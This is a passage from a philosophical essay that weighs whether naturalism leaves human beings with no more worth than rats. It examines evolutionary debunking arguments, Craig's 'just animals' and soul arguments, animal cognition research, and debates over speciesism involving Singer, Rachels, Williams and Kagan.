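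Street then asks the realist how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value. A realist who says there is no relation has to treat selection as a distorting influence. Forming moral beliefs would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. She argues that careful reflection wouldn't correct the distortion, because we can test evaluative judgments only against other evaluative judgments, which selection has also influenced.

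A realist who says that evolution's influence on our moral judgments is related to independent moral truths must claim that our ancestors did better because they could grasp those truths. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, that certain judgments spread because they led our ancestors to act in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the judgments were true. She thinks the rival is simpler, clearer and more informative. An animal clearly benefits from noticing a fire that could burn it, but it is less obvious how grasping an independent moral truth would help, since such a truth can't physically harm the animal.

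One of Street's examples is the widespread belief that killing human beings is much more serious than killing plants or other animals. A realist can explain this belief by saying that it is true, while Street says that ancestors who held it left more descendants. Her explanation also covers our tendency to favour members of our own group over outsiders, which many people now reject and which a realist can't plausibly explain as insight into the truth.

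None of this shows that a human being is worth no more than a rat. That is also an evaluative judgment, and Street's argument gives realists no more reason to trust it than to trust the judgment that humans are worth more.

### Linville's use of Street

Street keeps her naturalism and gives up realism. Linville keeps realism and gives up naturalism. In a comment quoted on the blog Dangerous Idea (2007), he says that he follows Street in distinguishing basic evaluative attitudes from full moral beliefs. Moral Apologetics' *The Case That Our Moral Knowledge Points Toward God* sets out his argument against evolutionary naturalism in four steps:

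1. If evolutionary naturalism is true, natural selection gave rise to human morality as a side effect.
2. If morality arose in that way, nobody knows any moral truths.
3. People do know some moral truths.
4. So evolutionary naturalism is false.

Linville adds a pack of rational wolves to Darwin's bees. The wolves regard obedience to the alpha as a supreme value and despise equality. In step 2 he argues that if naturalism is true, evolution shaped our moral faculties for fitness, not truth, so any true beliefs they gave us would be true by luck. On theism, he argues, God designed those faculties to guide us by moral truth, and we have the basic moral beliefs we do because they are true. Street argued that realists can't give this kind of explanation, but Linville can because he doesn't think unguided selection produced our moral faculties.

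Critics mostly attack step 2. How evolution would turn out if it ran again matters here, though it didn't for worth. In a passage quoted in Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)*, Wielenberg questions whether the laws of nature would have allowed us to evolve with radically different moral principles. He says that, for all we know, at least one of our principles was an inevitable result of the process that made us capable of moral judgment, though he concedes that his considerations are "hardly decisive". Even if he is right, that wouldn't show the principle is true, because evolution could reliably lead every intelligent species to the same mistake.

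Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the realist can answer Street whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this claim is true, selection has led us towards true beliefs about value, even though it did not favour them for being true. If it is false, selection has led us astray, and the realist can accept that sceptical result. Skarsaune concludes that Darwin adds nothing to the worries realists already had about moral knowledge. Mogensen (2014), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, also finds that the most prominent debunking arguments fail, though he thinks a successful one can be constructed. Fernández Gel considers an Aristotelian answer on which what is good depends on the nature of the species, so that rational bees and human beings could both be right.

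Linville's argument is therefore unproven, but it raises a problem for naturalists who believe that humans objectively have special value. They can't defend this belief just by saying it seems obvious that people matter more than rats, because that would seem obvious to us whether or not it was true.

### Craig and the genetic fallacy

Craig may not be entitled to an argument like this. In the 1997 paper he supports line 1 by quoting the philosopher Michael Ruse, who holds that morality is a biological adaptation like hands, feet and teeth and that its objectivity is an illusion. A few pages later, defending line 2, he says that Ruse's reasoning is at worst a textbook case of the genetic fallacy.

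Craig explained his view in answers to readers on the website of his ministry, Reasonable Faith. In *Our Grasp of Objective Moral Values* (2007), he gave the example of someone who says that you believe in democracy only because you grew up in a democratic society. Craig replied that this may explain your belief but doesn't show that it is false. He conceded that the evolutionary story does give us reason to doubt our moral sense, but only if naturalism is true. He repeated the point in *Are We Justified in Believing in Objective Moral Values and Duties?* (2015), arguing that if God exists, our moral beliefs are plausibly reliable even if they evolved.

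This position is consistent. Suppose you discover that you believe your neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist planted the idea. You would have lost your reason for thinking him a thief, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that he is honest. Craig can likewise reject the inference from "evolution gave us this belief" to "this belief is false" and still hold that, on naturalism, evolution gives us no reason to think the belief true.

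Craig makes the argument harder to defend in the same two answers by denying that there is good evidence that evolution produced our moral beliefs. In 2015 he quoted the biologist Jeffrey Schloss, who finds fairly compelling evolutionary explanations for behaviour such as parental care, but no coherent account of the moral beliefs that go with it. A naturalist can cite Schloss too, because if selection doesn't explain our moral beliefs, Craig has to show that, on naturalism, whatever does explain them would also have produced them whether or not they were true.

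A more serious difficulty is that line 1 is about what exists, while debunking is about what we can know. Craig told his reader in 2007 that objective moral values can exist even if evolution has programmed us to believe in them, but that holds whether or not God exists. Yet in 2015 he equated what he had said in defending line 1 with the claim that evolved moral beliefs are untrustworthy on naturalism. If he infers that there are no moral values from the fact that our moral beliefs are untrustworthy, he commits the fallacy he accuses Ruse of committing. Copan is more careful and says that the evolutionary story leaves the naturalist at best "agnostic" about objective moral values.

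Debunking supports at most the weakest of Craig's three conclusions, that on naturalism we have no reason to think human beings more valuable than rats. That is enough for Linville, because his third step is that we have moral knowledge, not just that objective values exist. To answer him, a naturalist has to explain how anyone could know that a human being is worth more than a rat, whereas answering line 1 only requires explaining how this could be true.

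## Whether humans are "just animals"

Human beings are animals whether or not God exists, and Craig doesn't deny it. In a class on Christian doctrine, Reasonable Faith's *Doctrine of Man (Part 5)* (2020), he said that man has a body akin to that of the great apes. He objects to naturalism because he thinks it makes human beings *just* animals. He went further in a debate with the philosopher Louise Antony, saying that when a terrorist's bomb rips through a Baghdad market, all that happens on the materialist view is that the molecules of a little girl get rearranged.

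These remarks share a form:

1. If naturalism is true, human beings are nothing but animals (or nothing but collections of molecules).
2. Animals (or collections of molecules) have no special worth.
3. Therefore, if naturalism is true, human beings have no special worth.

If line 2 is about all animals, it includes human beings and assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. So it has to be about *other* animals, and then the argument needs the further assumption that if one thing is nothing but another, the two don't differ in quality. Antony makes this assumption explicit in "The Failure of Moral Arguments". She argues that whether it is true depends on what "nothing but" means, and she distinguishes three meanings.

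### Made of, as opposed to, worth no more than

"Nothing but" can describe what a thing is made of. Materialist naturalists agree that human beings consist of molecules, so line 1 is true on this reading. But the added assumption is false. Diamond and graphite both consist of carbon, but only diamond scratches glass. The girl in the market could feel and hope, and her molecules can't do either after the explosion, so the explosion did more than rearrange them.

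The phrase "just animals" can also mark a contrast, as when a doctor says you have just a cold, meaning that you don't have pneumonia. On this reading, human beings are animals as opposed to immaterial souls. A materialist accepts that too, but it doesn't follow that people are no different from other animals. Humans and other animals could both lack immaterial souls and still differ in other ways, just as a cold and a sprained ankle need different treatment even though neither is pneumonia.

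Finally, the phrase can be used to belittle, as when someone says that an apology was nothing but words and means that it was worth no more than words. If human beings are nothing but animals in this sense, the conclusion follows. But then line 1 already says that naturalism leaves people with no more worth than other animals, and a naturalist who believes in human worth has no reason to accept it. Antony thinks that Craig's conclusion follows only on this reading. The argument can seem stronger than it is because a reader may accept line 1 on one of the first two readings and then draw the conclusion on the third.

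Antony also complains that Craig cites authorities instead of arguing that morality depends on God. Moral Apologetics' *A Critical Review of Is Goodness without God Good Enough?* replies that Craig does give a reason, and quotes his passage about accidental by-products. That passage lists facts about human beings that follow from naturalism, but it supports Craig's conclusion only if nothing else about human beings matters.

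Wielenberg compares the claim that, according to naturalism, humans are "just animals" to the claim that, according to theism, God is just a necessarily existing being. Theists do believe that God exists necessarily, but they also believe much else about him. Many philosophers believe that the number seven exists necessarily, and nobody infers from this that God is no more worthy of worship than the number seven. Atheists can likewise agree that people are unplanned and short-lived, and add that people reason, suffer and fall in love.

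Wielenberg allows that Craig might instead mean that people could not have such abilities at all without God. C. S. Lewis, for example, argued that human reason depends on an eternal rational being. But such an argument is about how reason is possible, and Wielenberg points out that it is no longer a moral argument.

The philosopher Paul Draper objects to line 2 instead. He thinks there is good reason to believe that animals have moral status, so being an animal wouldn't leave anyone worthless. His objection counts against Craig's strongest conclusion, that without God human beings have no value at all, but not against the comparison with rats. Draper himself regards belief in a special human status as a prejudice.

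### Whether a soul would make the difference

Craig gives one reason for thinking that naturalism leaves human beings no different in quality from other animals. In the 1997 paper, he says this follows if man has no immaterial aspect, such as a soul or mind. In a 2009 Reasonable Faith class, *The Doctrine of Man (part 7)*, he described the body as something we share with other animals, and the soul as the immaterial self. This makes it sound as though other animals have no souls.

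Craig doesn't claim that humans are the only creatures on earth with souls. When a reader asked him about this in 2015, he answered "I don't know" in *Questions about Body Soul Interaction* and referred the reader to his colleague J. P. Moreland, who specialises in the philosophy of mind and thinks that animals have souls too. According to the Gospel Coalition's *FAQ on the Human Soul*, a set of notes on Moreland's 2014 book, Moreland holds that an animal's soul has a less rich structure than a human soul, depends far more on the body and sense organs, and does not bear God's image. In *What Is the Soul and Is It Real*, Moreland says that for two thousand years most Christians have held that "the souls of men and beasts" are real and not physical.

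If Moreland is right, a rat also has an immaterial part, so the difference between people and rats must lie in the kind of soul they have. In the 2020 class Craig said that even if chimpanzees have souls, they don't have rational ones. He named self-consciousness, rationality and free will as sufficient for being a person, and argued that chimpanzees fall short on all three.

A student then asked whether Craig had taken these attributes from Scripture or from observing how human beings differ from the rest of creation. Craig said he had taken them from observation, but a naturalist can make the same observations. His main evidence was that chimpanzees can't master syntax even after thousands of hours of teaching, whereas a person from any culture can learn a new language, such as Polish. That difference would remain even if scientists proved that people think with their brains alone.

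Craig could reply that a brain alone couldn't think or be aware of itself, so these abilities are evidence of a soul. Moreland argues, for example, that a complete physical description of him would leave out his first-person point of view. But a similar argument seems to apply to a rat in pain, so this reasoning may support belief in souls without distinguishing people from rats.

It is also unclear why a soul would give anyone worth. Being immaterial isn't enough, since numbers are immaterial too, if they exist. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have to protect a soul that never thinks, feels or wants anything. A soul that thinks and loves is different, but the thinking and loving seem to be what matters, and they would seem to matter just as much in a creature that thinks and loves with a brain.

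Craig and Moreland also appeal to the image of God. On the podcast ThinkBiblically, Moreland said that we are human persons because we have a soul "that's in God's image". In the 2020 class, Craig named the image of God as the source of human worth and repeated with approval a remark by historian of philosophy Frederick Copleston that one human being is worth more than the entire material universe. On this view, human worth comes from resembling God. Craig says the resemblance consists in being a person, so the soul at most makes it possible.

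### Lions, sharks and small children

In his 2011 debate with Harris, Craig gave two examples to show that animals have no obligations. A lion that kills a zebra doesn't murder it, and a great white shark that forcibly copulates with a female doesn't rape her. He argued that if human beings are just animals, they have no obligations to one another either.

Craig is right that a lion has no moral duties. But it would have none even if God existed, so God's absence doesn't explain why it has none. On Craig's own theory, duties come from God's commands, and presumably God doesn't command lions because they couldn't understand him. Sinnott-Armstrong explained it without mentioning God: lower animals don't make free choices and aren't guided by any idea of what is moral, so moral rules no more apply to them than to an avalanche that kills people. Neither explanation applies to a woman who is tempted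 to steal a bicycle and then thinks of its owner, because she is an animal who can understand commands, choose freely and be guided by an idea of what is moral.

The examples also concern only the duties that animals *have*, and other beings may still have duties *to* them. Philosophers call a being that has duties a moral agent and a being to whom others owe duties a moral patient. A two-year-old is not yet a moral agent but is a moral patient, so it is still wrong to hurt one. Craig more or less agrees that small children are not yet moral agents. He said in the 2020 class that they are not culpable when they do wrong, because they haven't yet reached "a mature consciousness of a moral agent". He was talking about blame, and a person can be excused for failing in a duty they do have, but his reason applies to duty as well.

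A lion doesn't wrong the zebra it kills, but a tourist who set the lion on fire for fun would seem to wrong the lion. In Biola University's *Animal Consciousness Once More* (2016), Craig argued that animals other than the higher primates show no sign of being able to think "I myself am in pain", and so do not suffer as we do. But he allowed that they may be aware of pain, and burning can hurt an animal that cannot think about itself.

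Moral status is a matter of what others owe you. So even if Craig's examples showed that people have no duties under naturalism, they wouldn't show directly that people have no value. The two are connected indirectly, because nobody can be owed a duty if nobody has any, but things could still be good or bad without duties. In a world inhabited only by infants and lions, nobody would have duties, but it would still be bad if a forest fire burned the infants.

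### The puppet

Craig argues separately that people would have no duties under naturalism because, without a mind distinct from the brain, they would move like puppets. Against Harris, he gave the example of a person who is shoved into a stranger. That person isn't responsible for the collision because he couldn't avoid it. Craig concluded that without free will, nobody is responsible for anything else either.

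Compatibilists reply that a shove is unlike an ordinary choice, even if earlier causes settle both. If somebody shoves you into a stranger, you hit him however much you want to avoid him. But if you return a lost wallet because you think its owner needs the money, your action depends on your beliefs and wishes. If you had thought the wallet was yours, you would have kept it. Many compatibilists think freedom is the ability to respond to reasons in this way, and that you can be free even if your genes and upbringing made you someone who does. A puppet has no reasons to respond to, and its puppeteer moves it for his own purposes, whereas genes and sensory input have no purposes.

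Opponents of compatibilism point out that you didn't choose your genes or anything that happened before you were born. If those things settle what you do, they argue, then what you do isn't up to you. They also imagine a scientist who designs a boy's genes and upbringing so that he will grow up to murder a particular man, for reasons that seem to the murderer to be his own. Many people hesitate to blame the murderer. The opponents then ask why it should make a difference if blind causes had produced him instead. Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference, and others accept that the murderer is to blame in both cases.

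The dispute is unresolved, and Craig's argument depends on compatibilism being false. In Reasonable Faith's 2019 lectures, *Doctrine of Man*, he asked whether our senses and genes determine everything we think and do, "or do we have genuine freedom of the will?" A compatibilist would say that our thoughts and actions could be determined in this way and still be free.

Having a soul wouldn't guarantee freedom either. In the 2020 class, just after allowing that chimpanzees might have souls, Craig said that they lack free will and that causes determine what they do. He attributed their lack of freedom to their lack of reason. If freedom depends on reason, Craig is closer to the compatibilists than his puppet comparison suggests. He could still insist that a rational soul makes choices that no earlier cause has settled, but he would then have to show that only something immaterial could make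 such choices.

If determinism is true and compatibilism is false, people and rats are equally unfree, so free choice cannot be what makes people worth more. But people still have language and foresight that rats lack, and someone can still base human worth on those abilities.

### Degree or kind

In 1871 Darwin granted that human minds differ greatly from those of the higher animals, but he thought the difference was "one of degree and not of kind". The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan reacted against how generously Darwin and his followers interpreted animals. *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* quotes his rule that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do.

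Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, apply a similar caution to modern experiments and conclude that Darwin was wrong. They accept that animals learn a great deal about what they perceive, but think that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Even pre-school children see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and his co-authors also argue that no other animal thinks about things it can't observe, such as forces or other minds.

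Much of Penn and colleagues' argument concerns tests of whether animals understand "same" and "different". In one test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed versions of this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by sensing how varied each display is and choosing the one that is about as varied as the first.

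They support this with an experiment that Fagot and his colleagues published in 2001. Two baboons and two people learned to match arrays of sixteen icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but no better than chance when they differed. We would expect this if the baboons were sensing variety. Two identical icons have no variety, just like sixteen identical ones, but two different icons have so little that it is hard to tell from none. Most people call icons different if they differ at all. The experiment had only two baboons, but pigeons and other baboons also find such tasks much easier with sixteen items than with two.

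The commentators published alongside the paper disagreed more about the cause of the gap than about the gap itself. In *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) found the case against human-like reasoning in animals convincing, but asked whether external symbol systems produce the gap. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggested that animals might reason better about relations if they had whatever early experiences prepare children to do so.

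Other researchers questioned the gap between humans and other animals, especially over whether animals understand other minds. According to *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, Call and Tomasello concluded that chimpanzees do have a theory of mind in a broad sense, though probably not an understanding of false beliefs. They relied partly on experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred to go for food that a dominant one had not seen being hidden.

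Later work suggested that apes may understand something about false beliefs too. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes an experiment by Kano and colleagues in which apes watched an ape-like actor hide an object under one of two boxes while a human-like actor looked on. The ape-like actor moved the object while the other was away. When the other returned, the apes looked mostly at the box where he would wrongly expect the object to be. Penn's side could still say that the apes had learned a rule about behaviour, such as that people search where they last saw something. *Crossing the Rubicon*, a 2020 review, nevertheless finds that claims of human uniqueness "seem to progressively dwindle".

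Research from 2025 mostly continues that trend. Some scientists had proposed that only humans remember the order of a sequence faithfully. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* challenges this with evidence that both people and chimpanzees tell sequences apart more easily when they are framed causally or logically. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* reviews differences in brain development, nerve cells and cognition, and finds that none is strictly specific to humans. On the other side, *Beyond the Lab*, from March 2026, warns that animals are at best partial analogues of human cognition. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* still divides theories of human social learning into those that trace the relevant abilities to other animals and those that treat them as new.

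Some biologists object to using humans as the standard for other animals. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* criticises Darwin for comparing animal minds by their similarity to ours, because minds have evolved along many separate paths. *One Biology and the Status of Humans* argues that every species is unique and that humans are no more unique than any other.

Neither side in this debate helps Craig much. If Penn and his co-authors are right, human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. But they think the difference lies in how human brains evolved to represent the world, which contradicts Craig's claim that there could be no such difference without a soul. If Darwin is right, there is no difference in kind, but the evidence for this comes from actual animals, so it holds whether or not God exists. Craig would then have to say that God gave human beings special worth even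 though their minds differ only in degree. But if that is possible, a difference in worth doesn't require a difference in kind between minds.

There is little reason to think that differences in kind matter more than differences in degree. An electric eel can stun its prey with a strong shock, which a rat can't do at all, but nobody thinks the eel is worth more. A severe burn differs from a pinprick only in how much it hurts, but that is enough to make the burn terrible and the pinprick trivial. A large enough difference in degree can also make new things possible. A much better memory, for example, lets a creature keep a promise for a year, which it couldn't do if it remembered only the last five minutes.

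The experiments can show which abilities human beings have and other animals lack, but not which of those abilities matter morally. Even if only human beings can see that a nest is like a doghouse, that would be a strange explanation of why killing a person is worse than killing a baboon. A more plausible explanation would be something this kind of thinking makes possible, such as planning a life or caring what happens to strangers.

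## The charge of speciesism

Craig's last step is to charge anyone who gives up God but still ranks human beings above other animals with speciesism. He took the word from defenders of animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined it in 1970 and said he used it "to draw a parallel with racism" (quoted in Jaquet 2025, *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*). The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous. In 1973 he reviewed for The New York Review of Books a collection of essays about the treatment of animals, and began by comparing the cause of animals with Black Liberation, Gay Liberation and the women's movement. His book *Animal Liberation* followed two years later.

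### Singer's principle

Singer argues from the principle of equal consideration of interests, which requires giving like interests equal weight, whoever has them. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, illustrates it with a man, Hugh, and a pig, Pete. If listening to Chopin is exactly as good for Hugh as wallowing in mud is for Pete, then giving Hugh's interest more weight because he is human violates the principle.

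The principle doesn't require us to treat everyone alike. We don't let children vote, but Jaquet points out that their interests still seem to count as much as the equal interests of adults. It also doesn't make killing a pig as bad as killing a person, because, according to Singer, a person usually has more to lose.

Singer supports the principle by asking what people mean when they say that all humans are equal. Some humans are obviously cleverer or stronger than others, so he concludes that the claim must be about how we should weigh people's interests rather than about their abilities. In a passage reproduced in Animal Ethics' *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), he says that restricting the principle to our own species is as arbitrary as restricting it to our own race. He would extend it to every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

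Jaquet finds a gap in this argument. If only human equality needs explaining, a principle of equal consideration for *human* interests explains it just as well. Extending that principle to pigs requires the further claim that species doesn't matter, which is what Singer set out to prove.

### Craig's use of the word

In his debate with Harris, Craig said that if atheism is true, we give in to speciesism when we think that human beings are special and our morality is objectively true. The word fits the first belief better than the second, because someone who thinks human morality is objectively true needn't favour human beings. That morality might include a rule against tormenting rats.

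The charge doesn't fit Harris well either, because he wanted to base morality on the well-being of all conscious creatures. He asked the audience to imagine a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. He said that if the word "bad" applies anywhere, it applies there. Craig objected that Harris had merely redefined "good" and "evil" in non-moral terms. That objection may be fair, but it is separate from the charge of speciesism.

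Singer defines speciesism as a prejudice, much as Craig defines it as an unjustified bias. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) notes that this seems to make speciesism wrong by definition, and uses a more neutral definition that leaves open whether it could be justified. On Craig's definition, a naturalist can't defend speciesism but can deny that favouring human beings is speciesist. Craig then has to show that nothing justifies favouring them.

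### Rachels on Darwin and dignity

The American philosopher James Rachels tried to show something close to this in *Created from Animals* (1990). He attacked what he called the traditional doctrine of human dignity, which holds that human life has a special worth that other animals' lives lack. He thought the doctrine rested mainly on the beliefs that God made human beings in his image and that only human beings are rational.

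Rachels claimed that Darwin's theory takes away our reasons for holding either belief, though not that it strictly contradicts them. If natural selection can explain how human beings came to exist, their existence is no longer much evidence that God designed them for a special place. And if they descend from other animals, we should expect those animals to have some degree of whatever ability we prize in ourselves. Rachels called human exceptionalism "the moral effluvium of a discredited metaphysics", a phrase that the blogger Esther O'Reilly quotes in Premier Christianity.

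Rachels proposed moral individualism, the view that we should treat individuals according to their own characteristics, whatever group they belong to. Jaquet quotes Rachels's discussion of Eando Binder's story *The Teacher from Mars*, in which human students abuse a Martian who is as intelligent and sensitive as they are. Rachels says that a different kind of body doesn't justify treating the Martian with less respect.

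Individualism still allows us to treat a girl and a rabbit differently. We can send only the girl to school, because only she can learn to read. But that difference doesn't justify testing a painful eye drop on the rabbit instead of the girl, because being unable to read doesn't make the drop hurt less. If the girl would have nightmares about the test for years, that would be a relevant difference.

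Dixon (2007), in *Darwinism and Human Dignity*, argues against Rachels that something distinctive about humans does remain. Drawing on Darwin's thoughts about conscience, he bases a revised account of dignity on the human tendency to build the products of conscience into institutions. This dignity depends partly on whether people create institutions that respect the value of non-human nature, so people could fail to earn it, whereas the Universal Declaration of Human Rights treats dignity as something everyone already has.

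### One conditional, two conclusions

Craig, Singer, Rachels and the biologist Robert Trivers all accept something like the claim that if naturalism is true, human beings have no special value. In his foreword to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which O'Reilly quotes, Trivers says there is "no objective basis on which to elevate one species over another".

From this shared claim, a theist can argue as follows:

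1. If naturalism is true, human beings have no special value.
2. Human beings do have special value.
3. Therefore, naturalism is false.

A naturalist can start from the same line and argue in the opposite direction:

1. If naturalism is true, human beings have no special value.
2. Naturalism is true.
3. Therefore, human beings have no special value.

Both arguments are valid. O'Reilly accepts that Singer's reasoning is logical, so she concludes that his starting premise must be wrong. She compares this to going back through a sum to find the mistake. Singer used the same reasoning against fellow unbelievers in 2004, when he explained why he had refused to sign *Humanist Manifesto III*. As O'Reilly describes it, the manifesto bases our values on human welfare and dignity while holding that unguided chance produced us.

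The agreement is only rough. Rachels says Darwinism removes the support for special value, which is weaker than saying naturalism rules it out. Singer's principle doesn't depend on naturalism, since a believer in God could also hold that equal pains count equally. Craig usually argues from objective moral values in general, not from special value alone.

Line 1 rules out only the combination of naturalism and special value, so it can't settle which argument to accept. Suppose you are 90% confident of naturalism and 80% confident that human beings have special value. Then you must be at least 70% confident that both are true, and so that line 1 is false. If you become certain of line 1, you have to lower your confidence in naturalism or in special value until the two add up to no more than 100%.

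Whether you should lower your confidence in naturalism or in special human value depends on the evidence for each. Much of the evidence about naturalism, such as arguments about the origin of the universe or the existence of suffering, has nothing to do with human worth. The evidence for special value is mostly a strong intuition, and an evolutionary explanation of that intuition gives a naturalist some reason to distrust it. Craig can't restore trust in it by saying that God gave it to us, because he is trying to prove that God exists. But critics can't dismiss it as speciesist either without an independent argument that favouring human beings is wrong.

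The certainty that Craig's moral argument appeals to supports objective value much better than it supports the special value of human beings. Many people are more certain that torturing a child is evil than they are of naturalism, but they needn't be as certain that torturing a child is worse than causing a chimpanzee the same pain.

### What the charge leaves standing

Singer believes that value is objective but doesn't think human beings have special value. Craig's comparison with rats doesn't rule out this position. Singer thinks that equal pains are equally bad in a human being and a rat, and in later work with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek he has defended the objectivity of ethics. Craig needs a reason to reject this position, but he can't rely on the charge of speciesism, because Singer makes the same charge.

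Craig also needs a standard by which favouring human beings is "unjustified". If he means *morally* unjustified, he seems to rely on a moral standard that he thinks naturalism can't provide. Without objective right and wrong, favouring your own species wouldn't be objectively wrong.

Craig could instead mean that the naturalist has no good evidence that human beings are special. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) considers a similar reading of Singer, on which a prejudice is a view that someone holds on evidence they wouldn't otherwise accept. According to Jaquet, Singer rejected this as a straw man, because he thinks speciesism is wrong for violating equal consideration, whatever the evidence for it. The reading suits Craig better because it lets him criticise the naturalist's belief without assuming that any moral standard is true. But it supports only his weakest conclusion,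 that the naturalist has no *reason* to think human beings more valuable than rats.

Craig might also say that he is using his opponents' own standard. Many naturalists condemn racism as an unjustified bias, and he can ask them why favouring human beings is any different. This is a good question, but they could answer it more or less as Singer does, by giving up the belief that human beings are special and continuing to condemn racism.

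A preference, unlike a belief, may not need evidence. A woman can cheer for her home town's football team without thinking it the best in the country. If a naturalist likewise cares more about people than about rats without thinking people more valuable, Craig can't accuse her of believing something without evidence.

### Williams and the human point of view

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, an atheist, defended a preference of this kind in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He agreed that human beings have no special importance to the universe. But he thought that people who find this depressing are mistaken, because the universe has no point of view from which we could be unimportant either. In his view, human beings are important to human beings, and we have no other point of view from which to judge what matters. If Williams is right, we can't infer anything about our worth from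 the fact that the earth is a speck of dust in the universe.

Williams also denied that favouring human beings is much like racism. Racists seldom offer "because he's white" as a complete reason. They usually add the false claim that people of other races are stupid or dangerous. But "because she's a human being" does work as a reason for helping someone, and people who give it don't usually feel they need to add anything.

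He then imagined that wise and well-meaning aliens come to rule the earth and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some people might agree with the aliens and help them. Williams thought the appropriate question to ask these people was "Which side are you on?"

Singer replied that people have asked that question in many wars and racial conflicts, often to make anyone who doubted the justice of their cause look like a traitor. His reply is strong, because loyalty to a group can explain why people fight for it without showing that they ought to. A racist who gave skin colour as his complete reason would be no better than one who invented excuses.

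Defenders of Williams can compare loyalty to humanity with a parent's love. Jim may put his daughter Jill ahead of a stranger's child without thinking that Jill matters more in general. On the corresponding view about species, which Jaquet calls "indexical speciesism", human beings have no higher moral status than other animals but owe one another special consideration.

Jaquet doubts that biology is what matters, even in families. If you had one biological child and one adopted child, it would be wrong to give the adopted child's interests less weight. He suggests that what matters is having taken responsibility for the child. If so, species may be too weak a connection to justify much loyalty. You have never taken responsibility for most of the eight billion people on earth, and you may have a closer relationship with your dog than with them.

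Loyalty to humanity does not amount to special value either. If human beings may favour one another because they belong to the same species, intelligent Martians may favour Martians by the same reasoning. Williams therefore concedes part of Craig's argument, since he denies that human beings have greater worth independently of the human point of view. But he also gives naturalists a way to put human beings first without claiming that they have such worth.

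Favouring human beings in this way needn't lead to cruelty. *A Sensible Speciesism?* discusses Williams and defends the moral importance of being human, yet it calls the arguments against factory farming "utterly convincing".

### Kagan's challenge to Singer

Kagan, also an atheist, debated Craig on God and morality in 2009. He answers the charge more directly. He had long found Singer's attack on speciesism compelling, but came to doubt it. Jaquet presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma about what "like interests" means.

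If two interests are alike when they make the same difference to the well-being of those who have them, the principle of equal consideration seems false. Kagan imagines two prisoners who are equally miserable for equally long, one innocent and the other justly punished for a horrible crime. It seems that the innocent prisoner's suffering should count for more.

Suppose instead that two interests are alike when they are the same in every way that matters morally. Then the principle is hard to deny, but it no longer settles whether species matters morally. A person who favours human beings can accept the principle and say that Hugh's interest in Chopin is unlike Pete's interest in mud because Hugh is human.

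Singer chose the first meaning. He replied that equal consideration can justify punishing criminals because punishment deters crime and so protects future victims. Jaquet answers that this misses Kagan's point, which is that deserved suffering counts for less than undeserved suffering, not that we should punish the guilty. Equal consideration also conflicts with many people's view that it matters more to help someone miserable than to give an equal benefit to someone already happy. As a utilitarian, Jaquet suspects that these intuitions are mistaken, but he concedes that Singer can't assume so when arguing with people who trust them.

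Jaquet argues instead that we shouldn't discount anyone's interests because of a *merely biological* difference, meaning one that implies nothing about their minds. Skin colour is such a difference, and he thinks species is too, since some human beings have severe cognitive impairments. This argument avoids Kagan's counterexample, because guilt depends on what a person intended and did.

It is less clear that people who favour human beings have a merely biological difference in mind. Jaquet's 2025 paper discusses the philosopher Travis Timmerman's case of Anomaly, a baby born to two human parents. A mutation makes her genetically a member of a new species, but she looks like any other baby, and her mind will never develop beyond that of an average dog. Most people would say that she matters as much as any other child. Jaquet expects them to insist that she *is* human, whatever a geneticist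 says. If he is right, the ordinary idea of a human being isn't quite the biologist's, and for his own argument to work he has to show that the ordinary idea is morally irrelevant too.

Kagan thinks that most of us don't favour human beings for being human. The Uehiro Centre's *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* reports that, in the lecture behind his article, he gave the example of Superman, who comes from another planet. Nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan infers that we care whether someone is a *person*, which roughly means being rational and self-conscious. He calls his own version "modal personism". On this view, beings who are persons, or who could have been persons, have a higher moral status than beings who never could have been.

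In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) agrees that Kagan's proposal isn't speciesist in one version, where your interests count for more if typical adults of your species are persons. But he points out that defenders of natural law ethics, which bases morality on human nature, have long held this view, and that critics have written a great deal against it. Kagan himself says only that modal personism deserves further consideration, and that he isn't confident anyone can defend it adequately.

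If someone can defend this view, and the higher status it describes is objective, then naturalism is compatible with nearly all human beings having greater worth than other animals. That would undermine both the theist's argument and the naturalist's, since both start by denying this compatibility. Craig would ask why being a person should matter objectively if God doesn't exist. But that question is about what grounds human worth, and he can't answer it by calling the naturalist biased.

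### Prejudice among human beings

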